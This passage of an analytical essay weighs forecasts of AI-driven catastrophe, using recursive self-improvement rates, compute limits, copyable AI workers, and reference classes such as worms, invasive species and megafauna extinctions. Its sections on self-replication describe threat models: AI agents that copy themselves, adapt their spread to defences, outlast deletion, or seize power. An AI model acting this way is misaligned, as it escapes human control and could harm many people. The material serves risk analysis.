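Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast a field's software has improved with how fast its research effort has grown. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take 34 and 96 months at the bottom of this range, or 7.3 and 4.4 months at the top. The loop accelerates only if r is above 1, and the middle value is so close to 1 that a modest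 error could reverse the result. One of the models Lifland and colleagues use, also by Davidson, puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if better software can sustain the explosion without more hardware.

The value of r can also change. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that expects very large changes from AI, argues that a true explosion needs a loop that runs by itself, brings bigger gains each time and loses no efficiency. It predicts that friction will prevent this and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. METR observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, but the public version of METR's report leaves out the analysis of bottlenecks.

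### Computing power as a bottleneck

Researchers have to test their ideas, and AI cannot create more computers just by thinking faster. In Cotra's sketch, labour and computing power matter equally. If the amount of computing power stays fixed, doubling the AI labour then multiplies research output by only √2, or about 1.4. Each doubling of software takes

2^(1/r − 1/2)

times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. With r = 2, every doubling now takes 12 months. With r = 1.2, they take 12, 15 and 19 months, so an explosion turns into a slowdown.

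People who expect an explosion can answer that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If the same computers can run twice as many useful experiments after each doubling, the critical value of r goes back to 1. This reply is strongest if results from small experiments hold in large models. They don't always, as Anthropic found when its agents' method for supervising a stronger model failed to transfer cleanly.

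Even the square-root formula may overestimate the speedup, because it lets extra labour make up for a shortage of computers without limit. If every good idea needs some minimum amount of testing, beyond a certain point more AI researchers would add nothing. Companies are buying more chips, but factories and power stations take years to build. Anthropic lists chips, electricity grids and energy among the possible limits on progress. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an early limit, but little evidence about a self-improvement loop that has to run for several years.

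### AI as normal technology

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that AI belongs with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the most developed case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They reject treating AI as a separate species, "a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity".

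Their argument rests on how inventions come into use. People develop a method and turn it into products, a few early users try them, and finally whole organizations change how they work. The last stage is the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, which let them rearrange the factory around the assembly line. Narayanan expects organizations to need decades to make similar changes for AI, which no new model can bring about on its own.

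On this view, recursive self-improvement speeds up only the first stage. Hospitals, courts and companies still have to adopt the better model. Narayanan's example is new medical treatments, for which clinical trials can require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Some problems also have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Weather is chaotic, so even a superintelligent forecaster could not predict it precisely a year ahead. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster improvement in models from faster change in society, and suggests that better models will remove fewer of the barriers to that change than people often assume.

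Narayanan's wording about the loop has become more cautious. In an earlier conversation reported by O'Reilly, he said that he and Kapoor did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to these patterns. In the 2026 keynote, he described the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause of one. He still doubts that it would lead automatically to superintelligence. He argues that AI is much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, so the loop might greatly improve a model's speed and efficiency but do less for its creativity. He offered his explanations of this gap as hypotheses that need testing.

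Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy overnight, but a weaker one to doubt recursive self-improvement. AI companies can use their own models the day they finish training them, without waiting for a regulator or a customer. In little more than a year, programmers at Anthropic went from writing nearly all their code to writing a small part of it. Factories took 40 years to reorganize around electricity, but electricity, unlike AI, was not also doing the research to improve itself.

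Slow adoption also protects people mainly from systems that need their cooperation. A hospital can refuse to use an AI doctor until it has passed a trial, but an AI system trying to seize power, or a person using one to build a weapon, would not ask for approval. The argument about permission therefore loses most of its force against them, though physical bottlenecks would still slow them down, because growing a virus or building a factory takes time however clever the planner is.

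Narayanan replies that people can decide how much power to give AI. He compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting, and he thinks that people using AI can keep outperforming AI acting alone. But companies have reasons to give AI more control. Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human review slowed the company down, and the obvious remedy was to hand part of the review to Claude. Each such step may be sensible, but together they remove people from the process. Narayanan's prediction therefore depends on laws and habits that would keep people in control even when this slows a company down, and he says that achieving this will be hard.

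### From faster progress to catastrophe

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses faster research and catastrophic risk separately. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

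The earlier forecaster gave the three premises 90%, 80% and 40%. If the risk is 20% when the mechanism matters and 1% when it doesn't, the forecast is about 6.5%. METR's report might raise the forecaster's probability that AI will have the mechanism from 80% to 95%, but that would bring the forecast to only 7.5%. Raising the probability that the mechanism affects survival from 40% to 80% instead would bring it to about 12%. Evidence about what fast progress does to safety would therefore change this forecast much more than further evidence that AI speeds up AI research.

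Fast progress could reduce safety by leaving less time to find and correct mistakes. Suppose a thorough safety test takes three months, and a year of progress at the original pace makes models dangerous in some new way. Developers could complete four tests in that year, but only two if progress were twice as fast. If it were ten times as fast, the new danger would arrive in about five weeks, before they had finished one test.

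A loop with few people in it could also pass faults from one model to the next. Anthropic warns that the rare cases of misbehaviour in today's models might compound as the models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe before they have one, and want an industry-wide pause. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and also called for a pause. A takeover need not cause extinction, so someone who accepts Christiano's warning still needs a reason to think the AI systems would kill everyone.

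The same loop could make AI safer. Claude's agents far outperformed the two human researchers on a safety problem, and AI that speeds up all research would speed up safety research too. But the agents were trying to raise a score that people had designed for them. Nobody has a comparable score for whether an AI system more capable than its overseers will remain under their control.

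## Agents that can be copied as the missing mechanism

Critics of the base rate for AI also point to copying, which could matter even if AI never improved itself. They may have any of three claims in mind:

- People can run many copies of a trained AI model.
- The copies can do skilled work, so a company can buy labour the way it buys equipment.
- An AI agent could spread copies of itself without anyone asking it to.

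AI systems can be copied, but so can all software, and even a billion copies of a spreadsheet program wouldn't threaten human survival. AI would differ from most technologies if it could do people's work or if it copied itself, but evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the other. A company could run many AI accountants that never try to copy themselves, and computer worms copy themselves but can't do accounting.

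### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

Training a thousand surgeons costs roughly a thousand times as much as training one, but with software, nearly all the cost is in the first copy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson guessed that the first machine with human mental abilities might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Today's AI models already follow this pattern. According to *Train once, deploy many*, by the research group Epoch AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, but each running copy needs only a few dozen. Developers can spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person, because every copy benefits from the training.

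Since the 1990s, Hanson had been working out how agents that can be copied would affect an economy. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) considers emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains that would behave as the original people did. It imagines an emulated contract lawyer who would agree to more copies of herself as long as each could earn some minimum income. The copies would need no upbringing or law school. A single willing lawyer could be enough to push the wage for contract lawyers down to her minimum, because she would keep making copies until it fell that far. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, even though the total number of lawyers had risen.

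Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans* quotes Hanson's rule for wages in such an economy. The wage for a job falls to the cost of renting the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to make two of them compete. Suppose hardware costs $5,000 a year and the owner wants to recover $1 million in training costs within a year. Leaving out the extra payment, a single copy has to earn $1,005,000 that year, a thousand copies have to earn $6,000 each, and a million copies have to earn $5,001 each.

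Cheap copies would also remove a limit on growth. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson argues that each type of economy has been held back by something people could not increase quickly. Foragers ran short of food sources, farmers ran short of good land, and industrial economies run short of skilled workers. A standard formula shows how the last of these limits works. If K is the stock of machines and buildings and L is the amount of labour, output is proportional to

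K^(1/3) × L^(2/3).

The exponents reflect wages' share of income, which is about two-thirds in rich countries. With a fixed workforce, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, and doubling output takes eight times as many machines. Doubling both workers and machines doubles output, so if factories can produce workers as fast as they produce machines, the economy can grow as fast as it can build more of each. Hanson thinks such an economy might double every month or faster, compared with about every 15 years now.

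Trained models could bring a further gain, because a developer with more chips can run more copies and also train a better model. Epoch AI's analysis takes output to be proportional to

I × T^c,

where I is the computing power used to run the copies, T is the computing power used to train the model, and c measures how much training helps. Its estimates of c are around 1, in which case doubling both kinds of computing power quadruples output. With c = 0.5, output rises 2.8 times. Epoch AI cautions that the value of c is very uncertain, that the formula holds only over a limited range, and that falling prices would reduce the value of the extra output.

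### How many copies a developer could run

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* tried to count these workers in October 2025. It measured the models' work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

1. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 480,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, for running its models. From this and from ChatGPT's traffic, the analysis estimated that the company's GPT-5 model produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.
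2. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that would take a person an hour. An eight-hour working day therefore corresponds to between 0.8 and 8 million tokens.
3. Dividing 19 trillion by these figures gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers.
4. A second method counted a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in a working day, which gives about 80 million workers.

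Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 7 million copies, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Other assumptions can give answers outside that range. For example, if one copy needs as much computing power as some estimates give for a human brain, OpenAI could have run only about 100,000.

OpenAI has bought access to many more chips since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and the share of its computing used to run models that year at about half. Half of that capacity is roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.8 times the earlier figure, so the same model and assumptions would give about 13 million workers.

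These workers were already in use, because the chips were busy answering customers' questions. The count also covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and Epoch AI warned that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with the model. Even 13 million is a tiny share of the world's workforce. But the leading AI companies together employed only about 10,000 people, so the copies could greatly affect one field, such as AI research, long before they had much effect on the whole economy.

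Memory, as well as the supply of chips, limits how many copies can run. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model from memory along with stored data about the text so far, so long documents and long tasks slow it down. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that at the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips worldwide, running a leading open model, could have produced 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. Agents that work for hours on one project need the longer requests, so the same chips can support far fewer of them. Capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, and demand about tenfold.

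More efficient models, however, allow more copies to run on the same computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of copies at a given level of ability could grow 25-fold a year, with extra computing power contributing a factor of 2.5 and efficiency a factor of ten. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes very rapid progress in AI and predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power.

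Many copies are also less useful than the same number of different people. Hanson noted in 1994 that a family of copies would lack diversity of thought, which would be a disadvantage in creative work. It would also be a disadvantage in checking, because if one copy overlooks a mistake in a contract, a thousand others given the same contract may well overlook it too.

### Effects on wages, growth and survival

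Copied labour raises the question of a missing mechanism first for wages and then for extinction. For two centuries people have feared that machines would make workers poorer, but average wages have risen. Most economists therefore expect automation to keep creating at least as many opportunities as it destroys. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that AI that can replace people in every kind of work may break this pattern.

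Hanson's explanation of the pattern also shows why the pattern could end. He pictures all the tasks in an economy as a landscape, with the tasks people do best on high ground and the tasks machines do best under water. As machines improve, the water rises. Machines take over the newly flooded tasks, but they also make the remaining human tasks more valuable. In the 1920s, for example, mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands and raised the pay of machinists and car designers. So far the gains have been larger than the losses. But if much of the remaining land is at about the same height, a small further rise would flood most of it at once, leaving few human tasks to gain value. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* reaches the same result with a formal model, in which wages first rise with computer productivity and can later fall with it.

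Past automation did not involve labour that could be copied. Earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, and none of them supplied skilled labour in general. Copied labour is only partly available now, because AI can do a growing share of mental work but not yet all of it. Whether it matters depends on the outcome being predicted. A cheap substitute for most workers would plainly affect wages and growth, so the record of past automation is a weak guide to either once such a substitute exists.

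The link from copying to extinction is much weaker. Hanson, who has done as much as anyone to develop the economics of copied minds, expects people in such a world to live comfortably on their investments. He thinks robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone, because modern wars are mostly between separate nations and ethnic groups, not between people who trade and work together. His argument is less reassuring about trained models than about emulations, which would start with human motives. But the number of AI workers affects how much they could do without establishing what they would do, so anyone who argues that millions of them would lead to extinction also has to explain what the workers would want or what their owners would do with them.

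### Worms, germs and invasive species

A model copying itself without being asked is closer to the fear of losing control. In 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that several of the abilities a model would need for this were improving, though only in controlled, simplified settings. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026* that Anthropic warned in October 2026 that models were getting close to it.

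Few tools copy themselves, but many other things in history have. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* defines a computer worm as a program that runs independently and can send a working version of itself to other machines. In the late 1970s, researchers at Xerox built worms to do useful work.

The graduate student Robert Morris released the first worm to cause widespread trouble on 2 November 1988, on an internet that then connected about 60,000 computers. It reached thousands of them by the next morning and slowed many down by running more and more copies of itself. The totals are uncertain, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The press figure of 6,000 infected computers came from applying one university's estimated infection rate of 10% to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher thought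 the true number was between 1,000 and 3,000, and estimated the losses at $100,000 to $10 million. Most sites were rid of the worm within two days, and it did no lasting damage, although experts told the GAO that a few changes would have let it erase files.

Living things have a much worse record. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people. A fungus that people have carried around the world has probably wiped out about 90 species of frogs and other amphibians. Brown tree snakes reached Guam around 1950, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of the island's native forest bird species within a few decades.

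Anyone who cites self-copying as the missing mechanism therefore has a problem with the first question, because self-copying moves AI from the class of ordinary tools to another class with many members and its own record. Ecologists have proposed a rate for invasive species, called the "tens rule". About one in ten species that people introduce into the wild establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, or one in a hundred overall. A later study of vertebrates moved between Europe and North America found that about half succeeded at each step, or one in four overall.

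These are rates of spreading and doing harm. Nothing that copies itself has yet caused human extinction, so the new class, like the old one, contains no cases of that outcome. But it does contain many cases in which something that started small did enormous damage, and some in which a whole species died out. Moving AI into this class should raise a forecast of severe harm substantially and a forecast of human extinction by less.

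A sceptic can ask for an even narrower class, technologies that copy themselves. Besides worms, it includes crops, cattle and the oral polio vaccine, a weakened live virus that can spread from vaccinated children to other people. This class also has a record, though a mixed one, so subset defeat applies in the ordinary way. Crops and cattle have mostly stayed under control. The vaccine has prevented millions of cases of paralysis, but the virus sometimes regains its strength where few people are vaccinated. In recent years, these strains have paralysed more people than wild polio has.

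None of these precedents had general skills or could plan. The Morris worm had four ways of entering a computer, and once programmers had blocked them it could not look for a fifth. The programmers discussed their repairs on open mailing lists, which the worm could not read. Germs adapt, but only because some random changes spread better than others. The myxoma virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected when Australia released it in 1950. Within a few years milder strains had taken over, because rabbits infected with them lived longer and passed them on to more rabbits. A virus cannot plan such a change or prepare for a vaccine that scientists are still designing, but a capable AI agent might deliberately change how it spreads and prepare for defenses that are still in development.

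AI fits badly in other ways because it is worse at copying itself. A bacterium builds its offspring out of food. The Morris worm was a small program that ran on two common types of computer. The open model in Epoch AI's estimate takes up about 500 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes it runs on racks of 72 specialised chips. These racks are expensive, use a lot of electricity and have owners who may notice a stranger's program on them. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers, but they are less capable. An agent that wanted to spread would have to give up some skill to copy itself more easily, at least until efficient small models became good enough.

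### When a new combination counts as a new mechanism

Critics of the base rate can reply that each relevant feature has a precedent, but the combination does not. Computer worms and germs copy themselves quickly but can't plan. People plan, have skills and multiply, but a child takes about twenty years to raise and does not inherit a parent's training. (Many worried forecasters prefer the precedent of what the spread of people did to other animals.) An AI agent that could copy itself would pass on all its skills within minutes or hours.

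A new combination of features is not enough reason to set aside a base rate, because new combinations are so common. If we describe each technology by which of 20 features it has, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or just over a million. A record of 49 technologies can cover at most 49 of them, so nearly every new invention will have a combination that no earlier one had. For example, the first microwave oven combined a radar component with a kitchen appliance, but this was no reason to change estimates of the risk of human extinction.

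A combination of features should count as a missing mechanism when the features change one another's effect on the outcome. Alcohol and sleeping pills, for example, both slow breathing, and a person can die from taking them together in amounts that would be survivable separately. Records of people who took only one would badly underestimate the danger. Suppose the rate of disaster is 1% for ordinary technologies, copying alone would double it, and planning alone would triple it. If the two effects multiply, technologies with both features have a rate of 6%, and a forecaster can work this out without having seen one. The combination adds a mechanism only if the true rate is far from 6%, and showing that requires an argument about how copying and planning interact.

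An AI agent that could both plan and copy itself is a candidate for the missing mechanism, because it would escape the main limits on worms and on skilled individuals. Worms have failed because people found out how they spread and blocked it, but an agent that could plan might change its method. Skilled criminals and spies fail partly because each of them is one person, who has to sleep and can be arrested. An agent with copies elsewhere would survive the loss of any one of them.

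The fact that agents can be copied does not show that their combined effect would be large, because other limits remain. The copies would still need chips, electricity and some way to pay for them. They would also face better defenders than there were in 1988. Many of the people looking after computers then did it part-time alongside their own research, whereas a company today can set thousands of copies of its own models to search for intruders, which gives some protection against a model that copies itself.

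Recombinant DNA also combined self-copying with a new ability, and ordinary research with it caused none of the harm people had feared. An agent's copies would keep spreading only if each one made more than one new copy, on average, before someone removed it. A nuclear chain reaction has a similar threshold, and epidemiologists use the same kind of average for diseases.

Suppose each copy makes a new one every 20 days and people usually find and delete it after ten. Each copy then makes an average of 0.5 new ones, and an outbreak that starts with one copy will die out after about two in all, including the first. If the ability to plan lets each copy last 30 days, the average rises to 1.5, and one copy becomes about 58 after ten rounds of copying. If better defences then cut its life to 15 days, the average falls to 0.75 and an outbreak from one copy dies out after about four. Tripling how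 long a copy lasts therefore turns a nuisance into a lasting problem. Parts of a mechanism that each seem modest can matter a great deal together, and both sides could try to measure their combined effect through this average.

Even if each copy of an agent made more than one new copy on average, that would still be far from enough to cause extinction. The Morris worm's average was well above one for its first few hours, but its victims lost only some working time. Whether a more capable agent would do more harm depends on its goals and on whether it could act outside computers, and worms offer little evidence about either.

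## Choosing another reference class, and why the two sides choose differently

Someone who sets aside the record of earlier technologies then has no estimate for AI. A causal argument can supply a rough one, but many people prefer to choose another reference class. They have compared AI with jumps in economic growth, failed prophecies, the origin of life, new species, asteroids and faulty cars. Depending on the comparison, the record suggests that nothing much will happen or that almost everything will change.

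### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity* compares AI with the rare occasions when growth suddenly became much faster. He counts perhaps four: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He estimates that after another such jump, the world economy would double in a week to a month instead of about 15 years.

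The method comes from an older paper. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. In each growth mode, output doubles at a steady interval. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

The exponent a controls how sharply one mode gives way to the next. With a = 1 the two outputs add up, a large a gives a sudden switch, and a value near zero gives a very slow one. In the best fit, farming replaced hunting sharply (a = 2.4), while industry is still replacing farming slowly (a = 0.094).

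| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size) | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The industrial doubling time is shorter than the 15 years in economic records because the model puts the world in the middle of the transition to industry. If the next jump is as large as one of these three, output will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which one it matches.

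That narrow range depends on the choice of model. Hanson also tried a plain sum of four exponential curves, which fits the history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It gives a next doubling time anywhere from about three weeks to four years. He then fitted both models to data from before 1900 and used them to forecast the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold, while the plain sum predicted 35-fold growth and the model Hanson prefers predicted only 22-fold. The predicted dates of the next jump are even less reliable. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the jump would have come in 1976 or 1996. Only a comparison with the growth of animal brains put it in the future, in 2072.

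With a class this small, there is also a substantial chance that the next case will be more extreme than any before it. If the next case is like the n earlier ones, that chance is 1/(n + 1), which is 25% for three past speed-ups.

Most inventions don't belong in this class. Hanson explained in IEEE Spectrum that even fire, writing and computers left the growth rate of their era roughly unchanged. He expects machine intelligence to be different because it would end the shortage of skilled labour. So he needs a causal argument for putting AI in the class before he can take a rate from that class.

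The class also provides evidence about growth, not survival, though Hanson does draw one conclusion about power from it. With each new mode, the groups that started it seem to have gained a smaller advantage over everyone else, because ideas spread more easily and economies became more dependent on one another. Britain, for example, started the Industrial Revolution but did not pull far ahead of the rest of western Europe. Hanson therefore doubts that one AI in a basement could take over the world. The replacement class is also open to the objection that it is missing a mechanism, since a commenter replied that neighbours could copy farms and factories by looking at them, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server.

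### How the dispute got its name

In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, the LessWrong user taw put belief in a coming "singularity" in a much less favorable class, alongside all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. According to taw, these beliefs had a success rate of 0%, as did beliefs in almost all-powerful beings. The post invited readers to find a convincing class in which superhuman AI looked likely, though taw doubted that they would.

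Yudkowsky replied in the comments by putting taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he said had never been right either. He called the exchange "the wonderful game of Reference Class Tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with another that favours its own view.

His essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* says that if he had to pick a reference class, he would choose huge changes in how things come to be designed. That class has two earlier members, the origin of life and the point when human designers joined natural selection. He would conclude from them that forecasters who expect things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious. But he thought the exercise was worthless. If an AI suddenly and rapidly improved itself, people would say that it had resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy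 sped up, they would say that it had resembled the start of farming, and if nothing happened, that it had resembled the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

Neither of these classes can support a forecast. Yudkowsky's has a success rate of 100% because he includes only changes that turned out to be huge. The rate for taw's class is 0% if it covers prophets of the Last Judgement, but not if it also covers people who expected steam power or computers to transform the world. At most, taw's class is a reason to distrust people who predict a new world, whatever their evidence.

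People can also switch reference classes between topics. Hanson thought the obvious guide to meeting aliens was the record of earlier contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't instead note that contacts had grown more peaceful as technology advanced, and expect very peaceful aliens. Hanson used roughly that reasoning to argue that AIs would trade with people. Yudkowsky suspected that people usually reach a conclusion first and then look for a class to support it.

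Proposing another reference class can sometimes help, though. taw had also dismissed cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, arguing that everything that promises eternal life has failed. Rolf Andreassen proposed a different class, technologies that reverse what was once considered irreversible death, such as heart transplants and defibrillators. He then acknowledged that his examples all concerned the heart, which is a pump, while cryonics has to preserve a brain. Someone else answered that people have recovered after as much as an hour under icy water, so a cold brain can survive for a while without air. Nobody settled the matter, but the discussion had moved from promises of eternal life to the effect of cold on brains, which researchers can study.

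### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff thinks the complaint about reference class tennis is worth knowing but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of their rates is informative, and a list of them shows which class a high or low forecast has to rely on. He therefore collected dozens of rates in what he calls a rough exercise. The table gives his figures for fifty years.

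| Reference class | What the rate measures | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent or invasive species | Other species driven extinct | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Human extinction, starting from the Jeffreys prior | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | An incident that kills everyone | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
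| Known threats such as asteroids and engineered diseases | Human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

Depending on how he read and combined these classes, he got a chance of extinction from AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He separately estimated that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people. For that estimate he used further classes, including the share of the economy that governments and companies control. On these figures, AI is much more likely to take over a large part of the world's resources than to kill everyone.

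Some of the classes fit the question badly. Car recalls involve serious defects, such as faulty seat belts, but these are far less severe than human extinction. The rate for existing AI comes from counting serious incidents and extrapolating to one that kills eight billion people, and Freitas-Groff calls this fit tenuous. He gives most weight to new species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to everything else.

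His two favourite classes give 6.7% and 0.005%, a more than thousandfold difference. Averaging them equally gives 3.3%, almost all of which comes from the animals. A high forecast from this table therefore depends on what happened to other species when people arrived.

### What happened to the large animals

Half of all megafauna species, the largest land animals, died out after humans reached them, between about 38,000 and 2,000 BCE. If humans are the only example of a newly intelligent species, the rate is 50%. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of no species that they wiped out. He therefore also divides the human figure by eight, the number of great ape species, or by 450, the number of primate species.

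| Species lost because of humans | Humans alone | Averaged over great apes | Averaged over primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Every cell uses the same history, yet the rates differ more than a thousandfold. The choice of column matters most, and it depends on whether AI would be to us as humans were to mammoths or as chimpanzees are to mice. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who remarks that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Invasive species also give low rates. Each new predatory mammal on an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and plant-eating mammals did not raise it.

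Another difficulty is that the large animals disappeared over tens of thousands of years. To get a rate for fifty years, Freitas-Groff assumes that superhuman AI would act much faster than people did, and converts the years using estimates of computing power. The adjusted fifty-year average is 6.7%, not far below his 8.9% for a species' whole existence. If AI acted only at human speed, the same extinctions would support a much lower forecast for 2070. This reference class therefore depends partly on the claim that AI would act fast, which critics of the old base rate were already making.

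A sceptic can also apply the three questions about a missing mechanism to this class. Mammoths had no part in designing humans, whereas people build AI systems and choose how to train them. This control over design is plainly absent from the old cases and present in the new one, and it would affect survival if people are any good at it. Freitas-Groff accepts that it could make his rates too high, though he leans towards thinking they are too low. People killed animals through hunting and disease, which may have no counterpart in AI, but he regards these as examples of a species using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, which a machine could also do.

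The same questions count against the low rates. An asteroid has no aims and cannot adapt to attempts to deflect it, so the record of asteroid impacts may be weak evidence about a capable agent. Every class in the table lacks some feature that AI has or is likely to have, so if one missing feature were enough to disqualify a class, none of them would qualify.

### Using causal models instead

Yudkowsky's own remedy was to work out causes instead of arguing from similarities, even if that allows only "weak, vague predictions". In the comments on taw's post he compared flying machines before the Wright brothers with perpetual motion machines. Nobody had built either, so both had a success rate of zero. But people could have told them apart in advance, because birds are heavier than air and fly, and mechanics gave good reasons to think that no arrangement of wheels and gears would run for ever.

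Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) describes a case where a causal argument correctly warned that a trend might end. Single processors had become steadily faster for decades, through several changes of hardware, but stopped around 2004 because the chips used too much power and ran too hot. A researcher who looked into this for Muehlhauser found that the industry's roadmaps had described the main obstacles well in advance and correctly predicted that they would arrive between 2003 and 2005. But the roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 still listed target speeds that were far too high, and the researcher found nobody who had said that progress would stop, only that it might. Forecasters who reason causally about AI understand it far less well than these engineers understood their chips, so they should expect to do worse.

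Saying that AI is a subject for causal analysis alone can itself be a tactic in the dispute over reference classes. taw asked whether Yudkowsky was rejecting the outside view for almost everything. Yudkowsky replied that it works for traffic and project deadlines but not for the far future. taw objected that nobody has shown causal reasoning to be free of systematic bias. Hanson had already warned in *Outside View of Singularity* that people would make excuses for treating the next great change as an exception, as they had when they said the old rules did not apply to internet companies.

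The choice of method also favours one side or the other. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. Counting only causal arguments would therefore settle much of the dispute in favour of the worried side before anyone had discussed AI, just as counting only past frequencies would favour the sceptics. Yudkowsky could still be right about AI, but he needs to defend his choice of method as much as taw needs to defend a choice of class.

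### Combining several classes

Muehlhauser would combine several reference classes rather than rely on one. A visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general preference for Asian food, giving more weight to whichever has been more reliable. The visitor can then adjust the result for a known cause. Someone who has just eaten miracle fruit, which makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, should expect dinner to taste odd however good the reviews are. A later essay, *Multitudinous outside views*, makes the same case with the joke that "hedgehogs know one reference class, but foxes consult many hedgehogs", where hedgehogs and foxes are two kinds of forecaster.

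This guards against overconfidence, but the answer still depends on how one combines the rates. Freitas-Groff's fifty-year figures average 3.75% using the ordinary weighted mean and 0.03% using the geometric mean of the odds. To see why the two differ so much, suppose one class gives a risk of 10% and another gives 0.01%.

1. The ordinary mean is half of 10.01%, or about 5%. The higher figure almost entirely determines it.
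2. For the geometric mean, turn each risk into odds, which gives 0.111 and 0.0001. Multiply them and take the square root, which gives 0.0033, or a risk of about 0.33%.

The ordinary mean suits a forecaster who thinks one of the classes is right but doesn't know which. The geometric mean suits one who treats each class as a separate judgement of the same risk and doesn't want a single extreme figure to dominate the result. Both means are reasonable, and here they differ by a factor of fifteen.

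Under the ordinary mean, a person who gives the animals even a tenth of the weight gets a forecast of at least 0.67%, however safe the other classes look. A sceptic who wants a forecast well below that has to give the animals almost no weight.

Nobody can check weights for human extinction against past results, as people who combine election forecasts can do with hundreds of elections. Combining rates also risks counting the same evidence twice, since several of Freitas-Groff's rates describe the same human expansion. He reduced the weights of overlapping rates for this reason, but had to judge by how much.

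### Asking which features matter

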